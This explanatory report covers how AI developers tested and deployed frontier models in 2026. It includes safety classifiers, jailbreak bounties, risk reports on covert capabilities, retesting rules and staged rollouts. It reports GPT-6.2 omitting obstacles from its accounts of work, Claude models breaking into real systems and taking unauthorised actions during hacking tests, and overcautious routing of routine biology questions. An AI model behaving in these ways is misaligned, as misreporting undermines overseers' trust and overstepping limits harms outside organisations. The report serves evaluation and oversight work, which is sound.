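The evidence on finding flaws is weaker than the evidence on exploiting known ones. In April, reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level, and in May they were 262% above it. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised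 four false alarms.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. As Quinn points out, AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Anthropic therefore had strong evidence that one skill had jumped, but the practical effect was still uncertain. Restricting access gave defenders time, though perhaps not much, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

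### Claude Fable 5 and its safeguards

In June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to Glasswing's members, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If a request seems to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported this happening in less than 5% of sessions.

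With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on tests of offensive hacking, but nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests. Anthropic tested that separately. Outside participants in a reward scheme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any request, but AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test.

The 5% average is a poor guide to what particular users experienced. Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, Opus 4.8, and Silicon Canals reports that these included routine questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines. Biologists using Fable 5 were therefore often getting Opus 4.8 at a higher price. Anthropic said it had set the classifiers cautiously to release Fable 5 sooner, and planned to narrow them later.

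Such safeguards also affect later tests. A biology benchmark run on Fable 5 will mostly measure Opus 4.8, so testers should record which model answered each request. At first they could not always do so, because one safeguard altered answers to suspected distillation requests without notifying the user. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible (WinBuzzer, 2026).

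Three days after the launch, Anthropic had to withdraw both models. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials believed they knew of a bypass method. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Customers got the models back on 1 July, after 19 days.

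### Omitted obstacles in GPT-6.2

A developer can also respond to a bad result by changing the scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its users and developers intend. In two tests, though, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

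This seems a reasonable fix for Codex, but the underlying model still has the tendency. A customer who uses GPT-6.2 in another scaffold doesn't get the instructions, so they should run the test again. The fault also makes monitoring harder, because a user who thinks the work is finished has no reason to report a problem.

Before release, OpenAI also found that its new models resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier ones, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Developers who make such a change should also test the model on harmless requests, since a model that refuses more may also refuse legitimate work.

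### A safety conclusion that depends on limited capability

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. The report's first supporting claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. This argument can work even if nobody knows what goals a model has, because a model that cannot hide a harmful plan will probably be caught.

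In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the report's conclusion was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

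The argument therefore depends mostly on the capability tests. If they underestimated the models, the conclusion may be wrong, and if the next model is more capable, the company can't simply reuse that conclusion. A developer with strong evidence that its safeguards work would have less to prove again for each new model.

Outsiders could check only part of the case. METR reviewed only Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't have the fuller access that the company later promised evaluators. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk.

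A developer can give reviewers more access without giving the public more. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. Readers can learn what METR concluded but cannot repeat much of its reasoning.

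An outside review can expose a weak argument. In May, METR judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the configuration that was tested, so a company needs a rule for when to repeat the test. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model, any agent that substantially advances what AI systems can do, and significant changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as new features that make the old assessment inapplicable. Until 2026, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and ways of drawing out a model's abilities. The company now publishes periodic risk reports that cover its models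 up to a stated date.

Each kind of rule has a gap. Under the first kind, the company decides which changes are significant. A limit based on computing power doesn't cover an improved scaffold, which can raise a score just as much as a better model. With periodic reports, a new tool may be in use for months before anyone assesses it. A remedy that takes little effort is to rerun a small, fixed set of threshold tasks after every change to the model, scaffold or tools, and to repeat the whole assessment if the score moves by more than chance would explain. If the last full result was close to the threshold, even a modest change justifies a new full assessment.

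Retesting only before a public release may be too late, because a company's own staff use new models first. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block internal use.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first. This limits the damage from a fault, but rare faults can go unseen. If an agent completes 1,000 conversations without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At a million conversations a day, that rate would produce about 3,000 serious failures.

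The developer should keep the old version running and assign users to the two versions at random. Both groups then bring similar tasks over the same period, so a difference beyond chance comes from the version. If the old agent satisfies users in 80% of conversations and the new one in 79%, detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 25,500 conversations per version. Most teams could run far fewer than that as tests, but a popular product may handle that many in a morning.

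Developers can make a similar comparison without exposing users to the new version by replaying old requests. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's Codex tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, so if the monitor relied on that reasoning, flags may have fallen more than misbehaviour did.

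If the new version does worse, the developer can roll back by returning users to the old one. This requires saving the old model, prompts and tools together and checking that the old version can still read any data written by the new one. A developer can restore an old prompt in minutes, but this doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Someone still has to recover any files it deleted or correct any wrong refunds it issued.

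### Why production data cannot replace controlled tests

Records from real use include requests that no test designer thought of, and attacks that are visible only across many conversations. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partly to detect such attacks. But without random assignment, changes in these records are hard to interpret because users, tasks and model versions change at the same time.

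Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, and a quarter of requests are hard. Its overall success rate is 80%. A new version succeeds on 92% of easy requests and 54% of hard ones. Users notice the improvement and give it more difficult work, so 40% of requests are now hard. The overall rate is then

$$0.6\times92\%+0.4\times54\%=76.8\%.$$

The agent has improved on both kinds of request, but its overall success rate has fallen by more than 3 points. The rate can also rise while the agent gets worse, if frustrated users stop asking for difficult things. A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem because the mix of tasks stays the same.

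Real requests rarely come with a known correct answer, so developers rely on complaints, ratings or a language model's judgement, all of which can miss serious mistakes. Production data are therefore most useful for discovering problems, and controlled tests for finding which change caused them.

### Losses that the tests missed

In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on three bugs in its model servers that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September. The first began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how the servers shared work raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Engineers fixed the routing on 4 September. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third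 sometimes made the servers drop the most likely next token.

Anthropic's benchmarks didn't detect the losses, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The first bug would have been hard to detect anyway, because on a benchmark with one request per task, an error affecting 0.8% of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points, well within the usual variation between runs. The bugs also affected different services at different rates, so users' reports seemed inconsistent, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations. Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests and began running quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

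The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026, described earlier, were in the scaffold, so testing the model alone would not have revealed them. These cases are a reason to test the complete product as customers receive it, and to repeat the tests after release even when nobody has announced a change.

Safety incidents can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, was discovered only in August because the search had missed a set of transcripts.

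The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the search flagged. The review found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. The company's first search had failed because it covered too few records, so developers should check which transcripts a monitor receives before trusting a result that shows no problems.

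### Turning incidents into tests

Developers can turn safety incidents into regression tests, as they do with customers' complaints. OpenAI did this after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Its new test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model does more than it is authorised to do. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

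An incident can also lead testers to change how they run a test. In 9 of 43 runs of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Removing internet access protects outsiders, but it also creates a new version of the test.

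A test built from a known incident, like any test that guides development, gradually stops being independent evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. The fall from 48% to zero is good evidence that OpenAI reduced this behaviour, but only tests in different situations could show whether GPT-6 Astra respects limits in general.
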